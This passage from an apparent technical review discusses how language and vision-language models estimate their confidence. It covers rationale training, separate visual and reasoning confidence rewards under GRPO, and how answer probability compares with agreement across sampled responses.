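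Accuracy fell on 11 of the 18 tasks when the training data included rationales, but it rose by more than 40 points on each of the four arithmetic sets. Calibration was better with rationales on 12 tasks. On the five where it improved most, average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.506 with answer-only training and 0.059 with rationales.

Gains in accuracy and gains in calibration had a correlation of 0.97. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the tasks, but some of the correlation probably follows from how ECE is calculated. If a model gives the same answer in all ten samples to every question, its confidence is always 1 and its ECE equals its error rate. Any gain in accuracy then lowers its ECE by the same amount.

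For VLMs, a single confidence figure hides whether the model is unsure of what it sees or of what follows from it. Xiao and colleagues train models to state the two separately. The model describes the image and gives a visual confidence $c_v$, then reasons and gives a reasoning confidence $c_r$. The overall confidence is their harmonic mean:

$$\Phi = \frac{2\, c_v\, c_r}{c_v + c_r}$$

The harmonic mean of $c_v$ and $c_r$ stays close to the lower of the two. For example, a model that can barely detect the blue cup might have $c_v = 0.4$ and $c_r = 0.9$, which gives a harmonic mean of 0.55, while an ordinary average would give 0.65.

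Training uses GRPO. Apart from the weights on its three terms, the reward is

$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] - \left(\Phi - \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]\right)^2 - \left(c_v - s\right)^2$$

The second term penalizes overall confidence that does not match correctness. The third needs a target for visual confidence, but the training data contain no labels for whether descriptions are correct, so Xiao and colleagues estimate a visual certainty $s$ from the model itself. This estimate rises if hiding 80% of the image changes the model's predictions for its description, and falls if the model is unsure which word comes next. They also strengthen the penalty on visually uncertain words in responses with below-average rewards.

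The table shows averages over 13 benchmarks. AUROC is the probability that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Model | Version | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Without this training | 51.6% | 0.524 | 0.421 |
| | Best other method | 70.4% | 0.694 | 0.167 |
| | Separate confidences | 72.7% | 0.763 | 0.098 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Without this training | 61.0% | 0.553 | 0.401 |
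| | Best other method | 73.1% | 0.670 | 0.171 |
| | Separate confidences | 76.1% | 0.764 | 0.071 |

Separating the two confidence figures without the visual certainty term left the smaller model's expected calibration error (ECE) at 0.164, almost the same as with a single figure. With the full method, visual confidence averaged 0.79 for responses that people judged visually correct and 0.36 for those they judged visually wrong, compared with 0.91 and 0.74 for the original model.

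The target for visual confidence still does not test groundedness, because a model can depend heavily on the image and be certain of its description while misreading what is there. The visual certainty estimate distinguished correct image descriptions from incorrect ones, as judged by Gemini 3 Pro, with an AUROC of 0.746, so it leaves many errors undetected.

### Agreement with the rationale or with other samples

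The probability a model assigns to its answer can become misleading once it has written a rationale. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) show a model that reads a measurement as 3 inches when the correct answer is 2. As the rationale converges on 3, the probability of that answer rises sharply, although the model has not read the image any better. The high probability mostly reflects consistency between the answer and the rationale.

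They compared this probability with agreement across ten sampled responses. For each signal, they measured how well it ranks correct answers above wrong ones, on a scale where 0 is no better than random and 1 is perfect. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B when it answers directly and when it writes a rationale first:

| Benchmark | Answer probability | Agreement across samples |
|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 0.432 → 0.219 | 0.345 → 0.684 |
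| MMMU-Pro (questions inside the image) | 0.450 → 0.123 | 0.107 → 0.434 |
| OK-VQA (general knowledge) | 0.525 → 0.241 | 0.436 → 0.478 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet (cat and dog breeds) | 0.710 → 0.231 | 0.525 → 0.264 |

When the model wrote a rationale, its answer probability became a worse signal of correctness on all four benchmarks, even where the rationale improved accuracy. Agreement across samples became a better signal on three benchmarks and a worse one only on pet breeds, where writing a rationale also lowered accuracy. A version of the model trained to reason showed a larger contrast on MathVista, with 0.011 for the answer probability and 0.767 for agreement.

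To test the explanation, Welch and colleagues took 3,900 responses to OK-VQA in which the rationale mentioned the answer. They masked those mentions and recalculated the probability of the same answer. The probability's ranking score rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 achieved without a rationale. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. Naming the answer in the rationale therefore makes the probability less informative about correctness. This is a concern for GRPO-CARE, which bases its consistency bonus on a similar probability, though it gives the bonus only to correct answers.

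Agreement across samples is not always the best signal of a correct answer. *Do LVLMs Know What They Know?* (Ding, Ni and Bi, 2025) compared it with answer probability and stated confidence in three VLMs, using each to decide whether to trust or reject an answer. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answer probability gave the right decision more often than agreement on all three benchmarks, including 79.2% versus 54.5% on Dyn-VQA, which has multi-step questions. Agreement did better in most of the tests of LLaVA-1.5-7B and DeepSeek-VL2. Stated confidence was often too high.

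Some of the high figures in that study mean less than they seem to. Agreement led to the right decision about whether to accept LLaVA's answer for 89.8% of its answers on Dyn-VQA. But LLaVA was wrong so often that rejecting every answer was the right decision 90.0% of the time, and it did reject every answer when Ding and colleagues told it that they doubted its answers.

No study seems to have compared judged rationale-answer consistency with agreement across samples on the same responses. The available results favor agreement, at least for models that reason in writing, because it ranked answers well on MathVista, while consistency gave users no information about correctness on PuzzleVQA. But these results come from different models and benchmarks. Agreement also requires ten responses instead of one and, like semantic entropy, misses errors that the model makes every time.
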